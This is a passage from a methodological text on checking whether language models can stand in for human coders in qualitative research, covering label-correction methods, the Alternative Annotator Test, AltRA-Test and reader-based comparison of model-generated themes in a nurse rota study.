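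The team also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the errors. With just 100 human labels and no model, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels were mixed without correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method brought false positives down to the expected level, but they increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. This happens because, as in the rota example, a corrected estimate has a standard error much closer to that of the small human sample than to that of 2,000 labels, so many differences that looked significant no longer do. That loss is acceptable in a study that claims a new finding, but it is a poor outcome for researchers who hoped a model would make up for a small budget.

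### Whether a model can replace a human coder

An agreement score doesn't tell a researcher whether the model is good enough to take a coder's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or no. It requires at least three human coders and usually 50 to 100 items. In the rota study, with coders A, B and C, it would work as follows:

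1. Set A aside. For each segment, compare A's decision and the model's decision with those of B and C.
2. Calculate how often the model matches B and C at least as well as A does, and how often A matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from A's figure to allow for the extra cost of human coding. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained coders and 0.2 for experts.
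4. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than A's reduced figure. If it is, the model has beaten A.
5. Repeat with B and C, adjusting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the coders, which here means two of the three.

Calderon and colleagues tried this with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised that to nine. Results also varied within datasets. All the models that could process images passed when judging the colours of skin lesions but struggled with the lesions' shape. In a dataset on emotional support for queer teenagers, every model failed on four of the ten aspects, often those that required the most understanding of context.

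When a code is rare, a model can pass the test without marking any segments. Suppose A, B and C agree perfectly and mark 9% of 200 segments. A model that marks nothing ties with each of them on the other 91%, so its figure is 0.91 against A's 1.00. The margin for trained coders lowers A's figure to 0.85, and the model passes. Studies with rare codes need the modified version that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels. They also warn that a model can pass by beating weak coders, so a paper should report how well the humans agreed with one another.

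The original test requires the same people to code every item, but large teams often divide the work. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws groups of human codes for each item, replaces one code in each group with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 items are often enough. In its experiments with real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended most on the task.

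### Comparing themes, which have no answer key

None of these measures works for themes that a researcher develops from the data, because no fixed list of segments exists for judging a theme such as "loss of belonging" right or wrong. When no reference coding exists, Zupic suggests checking whether results are stable, but a model can repeat a bad theme in every run.

Some studies use a rating scale instead. In the inductive part of their study, Hill and colleagues rated how well each analysis captured 14 codes the panel had developed, on a scale from 1 (poor agreement) to 5. The two blinded analysts averaged 3.6 and 4.1, and the three model tools' averages ranged from 3.6 to 4.1. Only ChatGPT-5 met the study's standard for non-inferiority. Claude 4 Sonnet had exactly the same average as the first analyst but did not meet the standard, because its ratings varied more and 14 codes are too few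 for a precise comparison.

The individual ratings are more informative than the averages. On the fragmentation of care, ChatGPT-5 scored 5 and Claude scored 1. In the written comparison, the models tended to treat impersonal care as a fault in the system, while the human analysts wrote about how it felt to the patient. Neither reading is an error, but the difference would matter in a paper about patients' experience.

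Hutchinson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, used a similar rubric to rate GPT-4's thematic analysis of Australian news items and tweets about COVID-19 measures. They rated 13 of its 20 outputs as proficient, meaning close to a human analyst's themes, and seven as partly proficient. GPT-4's labels for individual texts (positive, neutral or negative) agreed poorly with human labels, with kappa below 0.5. The study used GPT-4 as it was in March 2024.

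Both scales measure resemblance to one human analysis, so a good theme that the humans missed earns nothing. A comparison by several readers can avoid this. For the rota study, it could take the following form:

1. Two researchers analyse the interviews separately, without seeing the model's themes.
2. Someone else puts all three sets of themes into the same format, with a label, a definition and a few quotations that a program has already checked, and removes any sign of who or what produced them.
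3. Three readers who know the transcripts but wrote none of the themes rate each one alone before they discuss it. They judge whether the passages support it, which contrary cases it ignores and whether it says more than the interview questions already did.
4. The paper reports every reader's ratings and reasons, including the disagreements.

The second human analysis provides a baseline for judging how much the model's themes differ from a researcher's. If they differ from each researcher's no more than the researchers' themes differ from each other, the difference alone is no reason to reject them. The readers can also find themes that lack support and nurses whom an analysis has left out. They can't establish which set of themes is correct, and fluent wording may sway them, so the themes need a common format. With only three readers, an average rating means little, but one reader's reason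 for a rating can be decisive. If a reader points out that "loss of control" ignores the nurses who asked for the new rota, the researcher can go back to those interviews and check whether the theme still holds.
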